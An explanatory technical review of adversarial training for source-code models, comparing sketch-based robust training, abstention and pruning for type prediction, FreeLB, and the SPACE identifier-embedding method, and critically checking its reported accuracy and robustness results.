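DAMP's adversary can rename one variable or add one unused variable. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel et al., 2020) defined a stronger adversary, which can apply up to $k$ transformations in a row. With eight kinds of transformation and $k = 5$, there are $8^5 = 32{,}768$ possible sequences of five, not counting the choice of names.

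Gradients can help choose a name, but they can't say whether to insert a statement or rename a parameter. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore split the search in two. They first applied the transformations and left holes wherever a name was needed. The resulting incomplete programs are called sketches. For the `total` function, the sketch for inserting an unused variable could look like this:

```java
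int total(int[] prices) {
    int HOLE = 3;
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < prices.length; i++) {
        sum += prices[i];
    }
    return sum;
}
```

A sketch for renaming `sum` would replace every occurrence of the name with the same hole. The structure of a sketch doesn't depend on the model's weights, so software can generate all the sketches before training begins. During training, the algorithm uses the gradient to pick a name for each hole in each sketch, then trains the model on the completed program with the highest loss.

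This still takes a lot of computation, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues simplified it further. They trained against single transformations instead of sequences of them, and ran the attack only once every one or two passes over the data. Much of the time, the model was therefore training on programs chosen to mislead an earlier version of itself. They also used a weighted mixture of the losses on original and attacked programs, so the model kept learning from ordinary code.

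The task was again to predict a method's name. Adversarial training made the models more robust, and in most of the settings tested it also raised F1 on unmodified programs. This is a little surprising, because variable names are useful evidence in this task, and we would expect a loss from the previous section's argument. One possible reason is that a single transformation leaves most of a method's names unchanged, so the model can learn not to depend on any one name while still using the rest. The gain could also come from the extra variety in the training data, which doesn't require a worst-case search.

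Henkel, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) later published a revised version of *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* with a broader evaluation. Robust training did better than data augmentation in every comparison, which suggests that the search itself helped. The robust models also performed better on code from sources outside the training data, but had no clear advantage on a different programming language. Code2seq, the more advanced of the two architectures, was harder to make robust than the simpler one and had weaknesses that the simpler one lacked.

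### Abstaining and pruning

Bielik and Vechev worked on type prediction, in which a model labels each expression in a JavaScript or TypeScript program with a type, such as number or string. A compiler supplied the correct labels after analysing all the files in each project. The model received only one file at a time, so when another file determined a parameter's type, the parameter's name was sometimes the best clue.

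The adversary could rename variables and object fields, add function parameters, insert dead code and make similar changes. It could also replace the number 2 with 7, which alters what a program does but not the type of the expression, because the changes only had to preserve the label. During training, Bielik and Vechev sampled 20 sets of changes at random for each example. During testing they tried 1,300, and counted a prediction as robust only if none of them caused an error. For models that always answer, the share of robust predictions is the robust accuracy.

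Bielik and Vechev tested a recurrent network (LSTM), an existing type predictor (DeepTyper) and three networks that process programs as graphs (GCN, GGNN and GNT). They applied their full method, which combines adversarial training with abstention and pruning, to two of the graph networks. Each pair of figures in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Full method |
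|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2% / 44.9% | 87.5% / 51.9% | – |
| DeepTyper | 88.4% / 52.4% | 87.1% / 55.1% | – |
| GCN | 82.6% / 49.1% | 81.9% / 49.3% | – |
| GNT | 89.3% / 47.4% | 88.3% / 50.0% | 86.6% / 62.3% |
| GGNN | 86.7% / 52.1% | 86.1% / 57.9% | 87.7% / 67.0% |

Adversarial training alone raised robust accuracy by 0.2 to 7 points. It lowered clean accuracy in all five networks, by 0.6 to 1.3 points, though some of these drops are no larger than the variation between training runs. Bielik and Vechev think the gains were small because a typical network's prediction depends on the whole program, which may have hundreds of lines. A change anywhere in the program can therefore change the prediction, and there are too many possible changes to train against.

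Their solution was to make each prediction depend on less of the program. The graph networks pass information between parts of a program along edges, such as the edge from a function call to its arguments. If no path of edges leads from a variable to the expression in question, renaming the variable can't affect the prediction. In one example, the model predicts the type of `parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix)`. The answer is "number" whatever the arguments are called, so the function's name and the number of arguments are enough to predict it.

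To decide what to prune, the method uses gradients to measure how much each part of the program influences the prediction. It then solves an optimisation problem to find a small set of edge types that still connects the influential parts to the expression. The method keeps or removes all edges of the same type, based on the kinds of syntax they join. If the choice depended on the whole program, an attacker could influence the pruning instead of the prediction.

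Few edges would be removable if the model had to answer every question, including the hard ones. Bielik and Vechev therefore added an "abstain" label and changed the loss to

$$-\log\big(o\,p_y + p_{\text{abstain}}\big),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label and $p_{\text{abstain}}$ the probability of abstaining. The weight $o$ starts at the number of labels, so a correct answer is worth much more than abstaining. It then falls towards 1, where the two are worth the same and only probability on wrong labels adds to the loss. If a model gives the correct label 30%, abstention 60% and the wrong labels 10%, its loss at $o = 1$ is about 0.1, compared with 1.2 under ordinary training for a correct label at 30%.

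The first model makes a prediction only when its confidence is very high. The method adds these predictions to the program as annotations, and a second model trains on the remaining cases with the annotations as extra evidence. For example, once the first model has predicted that `parseInt(...)` returns a number, the second can infer the type of `v` in `v = parseInt(...)`. GNT needed seven such models and GGNN needed eight. The method is slow because the models have to train one after another.

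At the strictest setting, the GNT models abstained on about 70% of the test examples and were robust on 99.98%. This figure counts abstentions as successes, so a model that always abstained would score 100%. GNT answered 29.3% of the examples correctly before the attack, and 90% of those answers stayed correct under every change that Bielik and Vechev tried. It therefore stayed correct under attack on about 26% of all examples, compared with 50% for GNT with plain adversarial training. Abstention is useful in a code editor that can leave a type blank, but the 99.98% and 50% figures measure different things.

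For the full-method results in the table, one more model answers everything that the others abstained on. The combined models therefore never abstain, and their scores are comparable with the rest of the table. Robust accuracy rose by 14.9 points over ordinary training for both networks, which is the 15% gain that Bielik and Vechev report. Clean accuracy rose by one point for GGNN and fell by 2.7 points for GNT. Bielik and Vechev give GNT's loss as 1.7 points because they compare the full method with adversarial training, and they attribute the loss to the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

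The robust accuracies may be too high because the test used randomly chosen changes. Yefet and colleagues found that gradient-guided renaming did far more damage than random renaming, although they compared the two over only a handful of trials, not 1,300.

### Did these methods sacrifice accuracy?

Li, Wu and Zhao introduced the SPACE method in 2022 and presented it as a way to avoid a trade-off that earlier researchers had accepted. They write that the methods of Yefet and colleagues and of Bielik and Vechev failed to maintain accuracy on clean programs. Their only comment on the method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues is that it is too complicated to be practical.

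The charge that adversarial training lowers accuracy is fair for plain adversarial training in Bielik and Vechev's experiments, although accuracy fell by only about one point. Their full method lowered accuracy for GNT but improved both accuracy and robustness for GGNN. Their claim to preserve high accuracy is also selective, because the 87.7% they highlight is GGNN's result. That is higher than GGNN's accuracy after ordinary training but lower than the 89.3% that GNT reached with ordinary training. Yefet and colleagues' test could not have detected an improvement in clean accuracy, so it is weak evidence of a loss.

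The most important exception is the work of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which improved both clean and robust performance in most settings two years before SPACE. The new claim in 2022 was that this could be done with little computation and with pre-trained models.

That difference matters because these techniques don't transfer easily to CodeBERT. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) confirms that DAMP can't attack it. Bielik and Vechev's pruning needs a graph with edges to remove, whereas CodeBERT lets every token use information from every other. Sketches are less tied to one architecture, but each training step would have to run several candidate programs through a network that needs much more compute. Li, Wu and Zhao look for the worst case among small changes to the identifiers' embeddings instead of searching over real names.

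## How does SPACE search for worst cases among identifier embeddings?

SPACE, short for Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Embeddings, makes a program harder for the model by shifting the vectors for the program's identifiers. Unlike names, these vectors can change by small amounts, so the gradient of the loss gives the small shift that will raise the loss fastest. One backward pass computes this gradient for every token, so SPACE doesn't have to build and test candidate programs.

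Another reason Li, Wu and Zhao expected this to work was that language models trained on perturbed embeddings had often become more accurate on ordinary text, even though image classifiers trained against pixel changes usually became less accurate.

### Why perturbed embeddings helped language models

In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) trained a recurrent network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their method shifts all the word vectors in a review a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, then adds the loss on the shifted vectors to the ordinary loss. The error rate on unmodified reviews fell from 7.39% to 6.21%.

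They proposed it purely as a regulariser, a technique that reduces overfitting. They did not offer it as a defence, because a perturbed vector matches no word and an attacker who can only submit text has no access to the embeddings.

Random noise helped much less, with an error rate of 7.20%. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a random shift barely affects the loss. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) later reported a similar gap, with 6.74% error for random shifts and 6.12% for adversarial ones.

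Part of the gain from adversarial training may come from correcting the word vectors learned in pre-training. "Good" and "bad" fit the same places in a sentence, so a model that learns to predict words gives them similar vectors. In Miyato and colleagues' ordinary model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good". After adversarial training it was the nineteenth, because the training discourages vectors that let a small shift reverse the meaning of a review.

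On a small set of short reviews, however, a variant that also uses unlabelled text raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the unlabelled examples outweighed the few labelled ones, so that training favoured stable answers over correct ones.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to fine-tuning pre-trained models. It raised the overall score of the language model BERT on GLUE, a collection of nine English-language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. The larger RoBERTa model gained 3.6 points on CoLA, which has 8,500 training examples, and 0.4 points on MNLI, which has 393,000. This fits the idea that perturbations make up for scarce data, although RoBERTa gained only 0.7 points on MRPC, which has 3,700 examples.

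Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to invariance, meaning that small changes to the input change the model's output little. They cite a theoretical result that a learning method invariant to $T$ transformations can have a generalisation error up to $\sqrt{T}$ times smaller. They also searched for the largest rise in loss close to each test sentence. On CoLA, the median rise was 0.00061 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.00014 after FreeLB. On MRPC, the median rise was almost two thirds smaller with FreeLB, but the FreeLB model in that comparison scored lower than the ordinary one (91.17 against 91.67), so more invariance did not always mean more accuracy.

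Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared this approach with training on altered text. Perturbing embeddings significantly improved generalisation, but training on altered text, or adding altered data during pre-training, improved robustness more. If the same holds for code models, SPACE should improve clean accuracy more than robustness.

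### Projected gradient ascent and FreeLB

The standard search is projected gradient ascent. Let $\delta$ be a matrix with one row of shifts for each token, and let $g(\delta_t)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$ after $t$ steps. Each step computes

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \eta\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|_F}\right).$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Dividing the gradient by its norm keeps only its direction, and the step size $\eta$ sets how far to move. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ leaves the result unchanged if its norm is at most $\epsilon$ and otherwise scales it down to norm $\epsilon$.

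Ordinary adversarial training with $K$ steps needs $K$ forward and backward passes to find the perturbation, and then one more to train on it. FreeLB saves the extra pass. Each backward pass during the search can also produce the gradient for the model's weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients, which ordinary adversarial training ignores, over the $K$ passes and then updates the weights once. The model therefore trains on $K$ versions of each input, with perturbations $\delta_0$ to $\delta_{K-1}$, as if the batch were $K$ times larger. This is why the method is called "free large-batch" training.

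Dropout complicates the search because it switches off random parts of the network on each pass, so successive steps would move toward the worst cases of slightly different networks. Zhu and colleagues kept the same parts switched off for all $K$ passes, which raised the CoLA score from 69.31 to 71.12.

### Two rules for code

Li, Wu and Zhao use FreeLB but perturb only identifier embeddings, so keywords and operators keep their original vectors. They want to avoid the risk that perturbing a keyword will make the label wrong. As support for this concern, they cite *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, which studies English, not code.

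Perturbing only identifiers may also give up a benefit. The operators `<` and `<=` appear in similar contexts, as "good" and "bad" do, and perturbing them during training might push their vectors apart.

SPACE also applies the same shift to every occurrence of an identifier. Otherwise `count` could have one vector where the program declares it and another where the program returns it, as if these were two variables. If the tokeniser splits a name into several fragments, each fragment has its own shift, and SPACE uses the same set of shifts at every occurrence of the name. Different identifiers move independently even when they share a fragment, so `value` can move one way in `max_value` and another way in `min_value`.

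### One step by hand

This function counts the even numbers in an array:

```java
int evens(int[] values) {
    int count = 0;
    for (int v : values) {
        if (v % 2 == 0) count++;
    }
    return count;
}
```

The name `count` occurs three times. Suppose that it is a single token and that embeddings have two numbers instead of 768. SPACE starts with a shift of zero for each identifier, runs the model on the program, and computes the gradient of the loss at each occurrence of `count`. Suppose these gradients are $(0.3, 0.1)$, $(-0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0)$. Changing the shared shift moves all three vectors at once, so its gradient is their sum:

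$$(0.3, 0.1) + (-0.1, 0.2) + (0.1, 0) = (0.3, 0.3).$$

The norm of this sum is about 0.424. Dividing the sum by its norm and multiplying by a step size of 0.0005 gives a shift of about $(0.00035, 0.00035)$, which SPACE adds to the vector for `count` in all three places. The second occurrence would have moved by $(-0.00022, 0.00045)$ if the occurrences did not have to share one shift. If $\epsilon$ were 0.0003, the projection would shrink the shared shift to about $(0.00021, 0.00021)$.

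SPACE does the same for `evens`, `values` and `v`, then runs the model on the shifted program. This gives new gradients, a second step and a third pass. With $K = 3$, the setting Li, Wu and Zhao used throughout, one update of the weights averages the gradients from three versions of the program:

| Pass | Size of each identifier's shift |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | at most 0.0005 |
| 3 | at most 0.001 |

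The first pass is ordinary training on the unmodified program, so a third of the training signal comes from clean code, which should help protect clean accuracy. The algorithm also computes a third step, but no pass uses it because the weights have already received all their gradients by then.

SPACE normalises the gradient separately for each identifier. Every identifier with a nonzero gradient takes a full step of 0.0005, however little it affects the prediction. The plain version of the method, which perturbs all tokens, normalises once for the whole program, so tokens with large gradients move most. In a function with 20 identifiers that occur four times each, SPACE shifts 80 occurrences, and the combined norm of one step is

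$$0.0005 \times \sqrt{80} \approx 0.0045.$$

That is about nine times the plain method's step at the same step-size setting. With that setting equal, the two methods differ in how much they perturb the embeddings as well as where, so any advantage for SPACE could come partly from its larger perturbation.

### How small the perturbations are

These shifts are tiny. A shift of norm 0.001 changes each of the 768 numbers by about 0.00004 on average. It could turn `count` into `total` only if CodeBERT's vectors for the two names agreed to about four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two common words. Measuring the distance from each token's embedding to its nearest neighbour would show whether a shift this small can ever turn one token into another, and it would take little compute.

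The step size of 0.0005 is for defect detection. For code search, Li, Wu and Zhao mostly used 0.00005, which makes the shifts ten times smaller. They list the number of steps and the step size for each task, but not the bound $\epsilon$. In the defect detection experiments, $\epsilon$ could limit the shifts only if it were below 0.001.

FreeLB's perturbations were mostly much larger than SPACE's. On eight GLUE tasks, Zhu and colleagues used steps of 0.025 to 0.15 and bounds of 0.15 to 0.6 for the whole input. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) still uses these ranges for its FreeLB baseline. In the function with 80 identifier occurrences, SPACE's combined perturbation on the third pass is at most 0.009, about a seventeenth of the smallest of those bounds. This is close to the 0.01 that Zhu and colleagues used on WNLI, the ninth task. The models differ,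 so perturbations of the same size may disturb them by different amounts.

All these sizes depend on the perturbations starting at zero, as they do in the published algorithm. FreeLB instead starts from random shifts with a combined norm of roughly 0.6 times $\epsilon$. With that start, SPACE's first pass would no longer be clean, and a large $\epsilon$ could make its perturbations much larger.

Small perturbations can still improve clean accuracy. Miyato and colleagues rescaled each of the 256 numbers in their word embeddings to have a variance of 1, which puts two randomly drawn words about 23 apart. Their classifier improved with perturbations of norm 5, which shift each word by only about 0.3 if spread evenly over an average review of 239 words, leaving it far from most other words.

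At this scale, SPACE is better understood as a penalty on sensitivity than as a search over possible renamings. For very small shifts, the loss rises in proportion to the distance moved. Let $G_i$ be the gradient for identifier $i$, summed over its occurrences. If the projection plays no part, the loss is $L$ on the first pass, about $L + \eta\sum_i\|G_i\|$ on the second and about $L + 2\eta\sum_i\|G_i\|$ on the third. The average is

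$$L + \eta \sum_i \|G_i\|.$$

The added penalty is large when small changes to the identifiers' vectors would change the loss a lot, so training pushes the model to rely less on their exact values. With $\eta = 0.0005$, the gradient norms would have to add up to 20 for the penalty to reach 0.01. By comparison, a model that gives each of two labels a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, so the penalty is probably weak unless the gradients are large.

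The small scale also weakens the argument for leaving keywords unperturbed. If a shift of 0.001 can't turn `count` into `total`, it is unlikely to turn `<` into `<=`. A better reason to perturb only identifiers is that this concentrates the penalty on the tokens that renaming attacks change.

Reducing sensitivity near the original name might also help against real renamings, which move the vector much further, but it is not guaranteed to. Evidence from English text suggests that the size of the search matters a great deal. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested defences on a news classification task against TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. They enlarged FreeLB's search by removing its bound and taking 30 steps.

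| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% |
| FreeLB with the larger search | 95.1% | 51.5% |

Clean accuracy peaked at five steps and accuracy under attack at 30. Li, Wu and Zhao chose their step sizes by performance on each task's validation set. If those sets contained only unmodified programs, this choice would have favoured clean accuracy, and a larger step might give more robustness. Training with several step sizes and attacking each resulting model would test this.

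### What "semantics-preserving" means for a vector

A program with a perturbed vector in place of `count` has no source text. It can't be compiled or run, so it has no behaviour to preserve. What SPACE preserves is the form of a renaming. If `count` and `total` are single tokens with vectors $e_{\text{count}}$ and $e_{\text{total}}$, renaming one to the other adds

$$e_{\text{total}} - e_{\text{count}}$$

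at every occurrence and leaves the rest of the program alone. Any renaming that keeps the number of tokens the same can take this form, so a large enough search region would contain all of them. It would not contain a new name with more fragments, because that would lengthen the input.

An attacker who perturbs embeddings can reproduce every change to the text only if the bound is large enough to reach other words' embeddings. SPACE limits shifts to 0.001, so its attacker probably can't carry out even one renaming, although Zhu and colleagues describe an attacker who perturbs embeddings as strictly stronger than one who can only change the text.

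Larger shifts would make the label less likely to remain correct. Neither of SPACE's rules prevents `count` from being shifted onto the vector for `values`, which would merge two variables. Li, Wu and Zhao also count function names as identifiers. If these include functions that the code calls, a large shift could turn the C function `strcpy`, which copies text without checking its length, into `strncpy`, which takes a limit, producing a different program that may no longer be vulnerable.

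Like SPACE, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation*, perturb identifier embeddings, but they try to add explicit checks. They apply their method to CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. The search starts from random noise, with more noise for identifiers that receive more of the model's attention. They use the program's syntax tree to select identifiers whose names do not affect its function, and its dependency graph to discard perturbations that would alter control or data flow.

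Such checks can establish that an identifier is safe to rename, but they can't test the perturbed vector, because it doesn't correspond to any source code that a syntax tree or dependency graph could describe. For both SPACE and Chen and colleagues' method, the claim that the label stays correct therefore depends on which identifiers are chosen and on keeping the shifts small.

### The cost of training

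Ordinary fine-tuning makes one forward and backward pass per weight update. SPACE makes three, so it needs roughly three times the computation for the same number of epochs. Standard adversarial training with three search steps would make four passes per update. Finding the identifiers adds little computation, because software can do it once for each program before training.

SPACE makes training about three times slower. Yefet and colleagues reported a similar slowdown for their gradient-guided renaming, although SPACE works with CodeBERT and takes two useful search steps instead of one. Li, Wu and Zhao trained on defect detection for five epochs (complete passes over the training set), which takes about as long as 15 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. A baseline defect detector with equal training time would therefore need about 15 ordinary epochs, not five. The finished model runs no slower,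 because SPACE perturbs embeddings only during training.

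## Did SPACE improve both accuracy and robustness?

SPACE improved both accuracy and robustness in Li, Wu and Zhao's experiments. On all three tasks they tried, models trained with SPACE did better than ordinarily fine-tuned models on both unmodified and rewritten programs. The gains in robustness are large, and another group has since reported similar ones, but the gains in accuracy on unmodified programs are smaller and less certain.

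Li, Wu and Zhao fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT to detect defects, search for code in six programming languages, and answer questions about Java and Python code. They trained each model in three ways: ordinary fine-tuning, adversarial training that perturbs the embeddings of all tokens, and SPACE, which perturbs only identifiers.

The SPACE paper calls its defect dataset Defects4J, which is the name of a collection of Java bugs. However, the source it cites for the dataset introduced Devign, and it describes the data as hand-labelled C functions, about 21,000 for training and 2,700 for testing. Those sizes are close to the CodeXGLUE version of Devign, so the defect results belong with the other Devign results.

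### Unmodified programs

The table gives accuracy for defect detection, mean reciprocal rank times 100 for code search (averaged over the six languages), and BLEU for question answering.

| Task | Model | Ordinary | All tokens perturbed | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | CodeBERT | 62.08 | 64.85 | 66.01 |
| Defect detection | GraphCodeBERT | 64.06 | 64.45 | 66.12 |
| Code search | CodeBERT | 69.3 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
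| Code search | GraphCodeBERT | 71.3 | 71.5 | 72.4 |
| Questions, Python | CodeBERT | 34.86 | 36.15 | 36.47 |
| Questions, Python | GraphCodeBERT | 35.95 | 36.57 | 37.03 |
| Questions, Java | CodeBERT | 32.40 | 33.03 | 33.49 |
| Questions, Java | GraphCodeBERT | 33.22 | 33.84 | 34.11 |

SPACE has the highest score in every row. It beats ordinary fine-tuning by 3.93 and 2.06 points on defect detection, about one point on search, and 0.9 to 1.6 points on question answering. Even so, few answers to questions matched the reference exactly. GraphCodeBERT's answers did so on 6.41% of Python questions with SPACE, compared with 5.86% after ordinary fine-tuning.

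Perturbing all tokens instead of only identifiers produced more than half of SPACE's gain in question answering, but only about a fifth in code search. In defect detection, it produced 70% of the gain for CodeBERT and 19% for GraphCodeBERT. Either the benefit of perturbing only identifiers varies a lot between tasks and models, or some of these differences are noise.

In code search, SPACE raised the score for both models in all six languages. The largest gains, 1.5 and 1.8 points, were in Ruby, which also has the smallest training set, with about 25,000 examples. That fits the idea that perturbations make up for scarce data, but Python has the largest training set, with about 252,000 examples, and still gained 1.1 and 1.4 points. Training set size also isn't the only difference between the languages, because Li, Wu and Zhao chose a separate step size for each language and model.

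### How much of the gain could be chance?

For an accuracy of about 64% on 2,700 test functions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{2700}} \approx 0.9 \text{ percentage points.}$$

If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. SPACE's gain is three times that on CodeBERT but only 1.6 times on GraphCodeBERT, below the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance.

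This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because both models were tested on the same 2,700 functions and are likely to give the same answer on most of them. The GraphCodeBERT gain also passes the threshold if one model is right and the other wrong on fewer than about 30% of the functions, but the published accuracies alone don't show how often this happens.

A larger concern is variation between training runs, which sampling error does not include. Li, Wu and Zhao ran each experiment once, with the same random seed, because they lacked the computing power for more. A different seed changes the order of the training examples and the classifier's starting weights, which could easily affect the result on a dataset as small as Devign.

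The CodeBERT baseline adds to the uncertainty. Its accuracy of 62.08% exactly matches the figure published with CodeXGLUE, so Li, Wu and Zhao probably copied it instead of training the model themselves. In the original ALERT experiments, CodeBERT reached 63.76% after ordinary fine-tuning with a longer input limit than CodeXGLUE's. SPACE also used this longer limit. Measured against 63.76%, its gain would be 2.25 points instead of 3.93.

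The search results are better evidence that SPACE improves clean accuracy, even though the gain is smaller. The six test sets contain more than 52,000 queries, and the standard error of the average score is at most about 0.3 points. If SPACE made no difference and the 12 comparisons were independent coin tosses, it would win all of them about once in 4,000 tries. However, the comparisons share a seed, and tuning the step size gave SPACE extra chances to find a good result on the validation data. A more convincing test would give ordinary fine-tuning the same number of attempts and repeat both methods with several seeds.

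### Renaming attacks on defect detection

Li, Wu and Zhao attacked only one model on one task, GraphCodeBERT on defect detection. SPACE lowered MHM's success rate from 55.17% to 44.32% and ALERT's from 76.95% to 65.89%. Under ALERT, robust accuracy was

$$0.6406 \times (1 - 0.7695) \approx 14.8\%$$

after ordinary fine-tuning and

$$0.6612 \times (1 - 0.6589) \approx 22.6\%$$

after SPACE. Under MHM, it rose from 28.7% to 36.8%.

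Ordinary GraphCodeBERT classifies about 1,730 of 2,700 test functions correctly, and about 400 of those remain correct under the ALERT attack. With SPACE, these figures rise to about 1,785 and 610. If SPACE had raised clean accuracy but left the attack success rate unchanged, robust accuracy would have risen by only half a point. Almost all of the 7.8-point gain in robust accuracy therefore comes from greater resistance to the attack.

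The 11-point fall in ALERT's success rate is about seven times its standard error, so the choice of test functions can't explain it. But the model is still far from robust, because ALERT overturns two thirds of its correct answers. A classifier that always predicted the more common of the two labels would have a robust accuracy of at least 50%.

Li, Wu and Zhao also seem to have copied the attack results for ordinary GraphCodeBERT. Both success rates match the original ALERT experiments to two decimal places. The rate for ALERT's greedy search alone is 71.89% instead of 71.98%, which looks like a copying error. If the attack on the SPACE model was slightly weaker than the original attack, SPACE would look better than it is. A large difference is unlikely, because Li, Wu and Zhao must have attacked their other GraphCodeBERT models themselves, and two of those have ALERT success rates of 74.75%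 and 75.91%, close to the copied figure.

The MHM baseline comes from a restricted version of the attack, which can use only ALERT's natural-looking names. In *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, MHM drew replacement names at random, and its success rate was nearly three times ALERT's. The 44.32% for SPACE is therefore probably a poor guide to the model's robustness against an attacker who doesn't care whether the names look natural.

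### Code search and questions after rewriting

For search and question answering, Li, Wu and Zhao built new test sets using the three transformations that had lowered performance the most in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments. They tested every model on the same rewritten programs, which is a milder test than an attack tailored to each model.

| Model | Training | Search score, original code | Search score, rewritten code | Drop |
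|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Ordinary | 69.3 | 63.8 | 5.5 |
| CodeBERT | All tokens perturbed | 69.5 | 64.7 | 4.8 |
| CodeBERT | SPACE | 70.2 | 68.3 | 1.9 |
| GraphCodeBERT | Ordinary | 71.3 | 64.7 | 6.6 |
| GraphCodeBERT | All tokens perturbed | 71.5 | 67.1 | 4.4 |
| GraphCodeBERT | SPACE | 72.4 | 70.3 | 2.1 |

SPACE raised GraphCodeBERT's score by 5.6 points on rewritten code, five times its gain on the original code. With SPACE, the model scores almost as high on rewritten code as it does on the original code without SPACE. Four of the drops that Li, Wu and Zhao report for individual languages don't match the scores beside them, but the averages above are consistent with those scores.

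They also understate how well perturbing all tokens works, though SPACE is still clearly better. They write that this method typically reduces the drop by less than 0.5 points, but in their own results this is true for only two of the 12 combinations of language and model. For GraphCodeBERT, perturbing all tokens cut the average drop by 2.2 points, about half as much as SPACE did.

Question answering follows the same pattern, though Li, Wu and Zhao tested only GraphCodeBERT on the rewritten programs. SPACE raised the model's BLEU score from 32.40 to 34.91 on rewritten Python and from 30.12 to 32.86 on rewritten Java. Perturbing all tokens gave 33.32 on Python and 31.21 on Java.

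Altinisik and colleagues' work on English had suggested that perturbing embeddings would improve clean accuracy more than robustness. SPACE instead improved robustness more than clean accuracy on all three tasks. This may be because the attacks on code mostly change names, and SPACE trains the model to depend less on names, whereas an attack on English text can change almost any word.

### Does the gradient search matter, or the choice of tokens?

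Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, SPACE trains on three versions of each program, uses the gradient to choose the perturbations, and applies them only to identifiers. Li, Wu and Zhao tried to separate the effects of these differences by training more GraphCodeBERT models. Two used random perturbations, one on all tokens and the other only on identifiers. Another used data augmentation, replacing the perturbed embeddings with three transformed copies of each training program. The last column is calculated from clean accuracy and ALERT's success rate.

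| Training | Clean accuracy | MHM success rate | ALERT success rate | Robust accuracy under ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.06% | 55.17% | 76.95% | 14.8% |
| Data augmentation | 63.47% | 56.24% | 75.91% | 15.3% |
| Random, all tokens | 64.41% | 54.89% | 74.75% | 16.3% |
| Gradient, all tokens | 64.45% | 52.36% | 73.53% | 17.1% |
| Random, identifiers only | 65.08% | 50.27% | 69.54% | 19.8% |
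| Gradient, identifiers only (SPACE) | 66.12% | 44.32% | 65.89% | 22.6% |

Data augmentation barely changed robustness. It raised CodeBERT's clean accuracy by 1.2 points but lowered GraphCodeBERT's by 0.6 points. More training examples alone therefore do not explain SPACE's results, at least with the transformations that Li, Wu and Zhao used.

The choice of which tokens to perturb made more difference than the use of gradients. Perturbing only identifiers instead of all tokens cut ALERT's success rate by 5.2 points with random perturbations and 7.6 points with gradient-based ones. Replacing random perturbations with gradient-based ones cut it by 1.2 points on all tokens and 3.7 points on identifiers. Random perturbations of identifiers gave GraphCodeBERT better results on every measure than a gradient search over all tokens. For CodeBERT, Li, Wu and Zhao measured only clean accuracy, which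 was slightly higher with the gradient search over all tokens (64.85%) than with random perturbations of identifiers (64.57%).

This supports focusing on identifiers, but not necessarily Li, Wu and Zhao's reason for doing so, that perturbing keywords can make the label wrong. The strength of the perturbation may also matter, because SPACE perturbs a program more strongly than the all-token method does at the same step size, and the random versions may differ in the same way. The experiments also don't separate the effects of SPACE's two rules. Training a model with a separate shift for each occurrence of a name would show whether sharing one shift contributes anything.

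Random shifts to identifiers lowered ALERT's success rate by 7.4 points and raised CodeBERT's clean accuracy by 2.5 points. These gains are surprising because a random shift as small as SPACE's should have almost no effect on the loss. The random shifts may have been larger than SPACE's, since Li, Wu and Zhao don't give their size. Averaging three passes may also help if dropout switches off different parts of the network each time. Otherwise, the copied baselines or ordinary variation between runs may account for much of the difference.

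Under that last explanation, part of SPACE's apparent gain would also come from something other than its search. The missing control is a model trained with three passes over each unperturbed program, repeated with several random seeds. Until someone runs that control, the best estimate of what the search adds comes from comparing gradient-based with random perturbations of identifiers. The gradient-based perturbations add 1.0 point of clean accuracy for GraphCodeBERT, 1.4 points for CodeBERT, and 2.7 points of robust accuracy under ALERT.

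### Later comparisons

Two literature reviews, *Security of Language Models for Code* and *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* (2024), repeat the claim that SPACE improves both accuracy and robustness. Both describe Li, Wu and Zhao's results, so they aren't independent support. Researchers who later used SPACE as a baseline for their own defences provide better evidence.

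*Mutual Learning-Based Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Code Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared SPACE with a method called MARVEL. MARVEL trains two copies of a model together, one on clean programs and the other on programs with noise added to the identifier embeddings. Each copy learns from the other as well as from the correct labels, and a small network then combines their outputs.

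Wang, Chen and colleagues tested three models on five datasets against three attacks. MARVEL was more robust than both SPACE and a second baseline, CREAM, in 43 of the 45 combinations. They measured robustness by how much each method reduced the attack success rate, and reported an average improvement of about 32% over SPACE. Clean accuracy was at most 2.43% above or below that of the original models, so MARVEL roughly preserves accuracy but doesn't consistently improve it. It also has to run two networks, while SPACE runs one.

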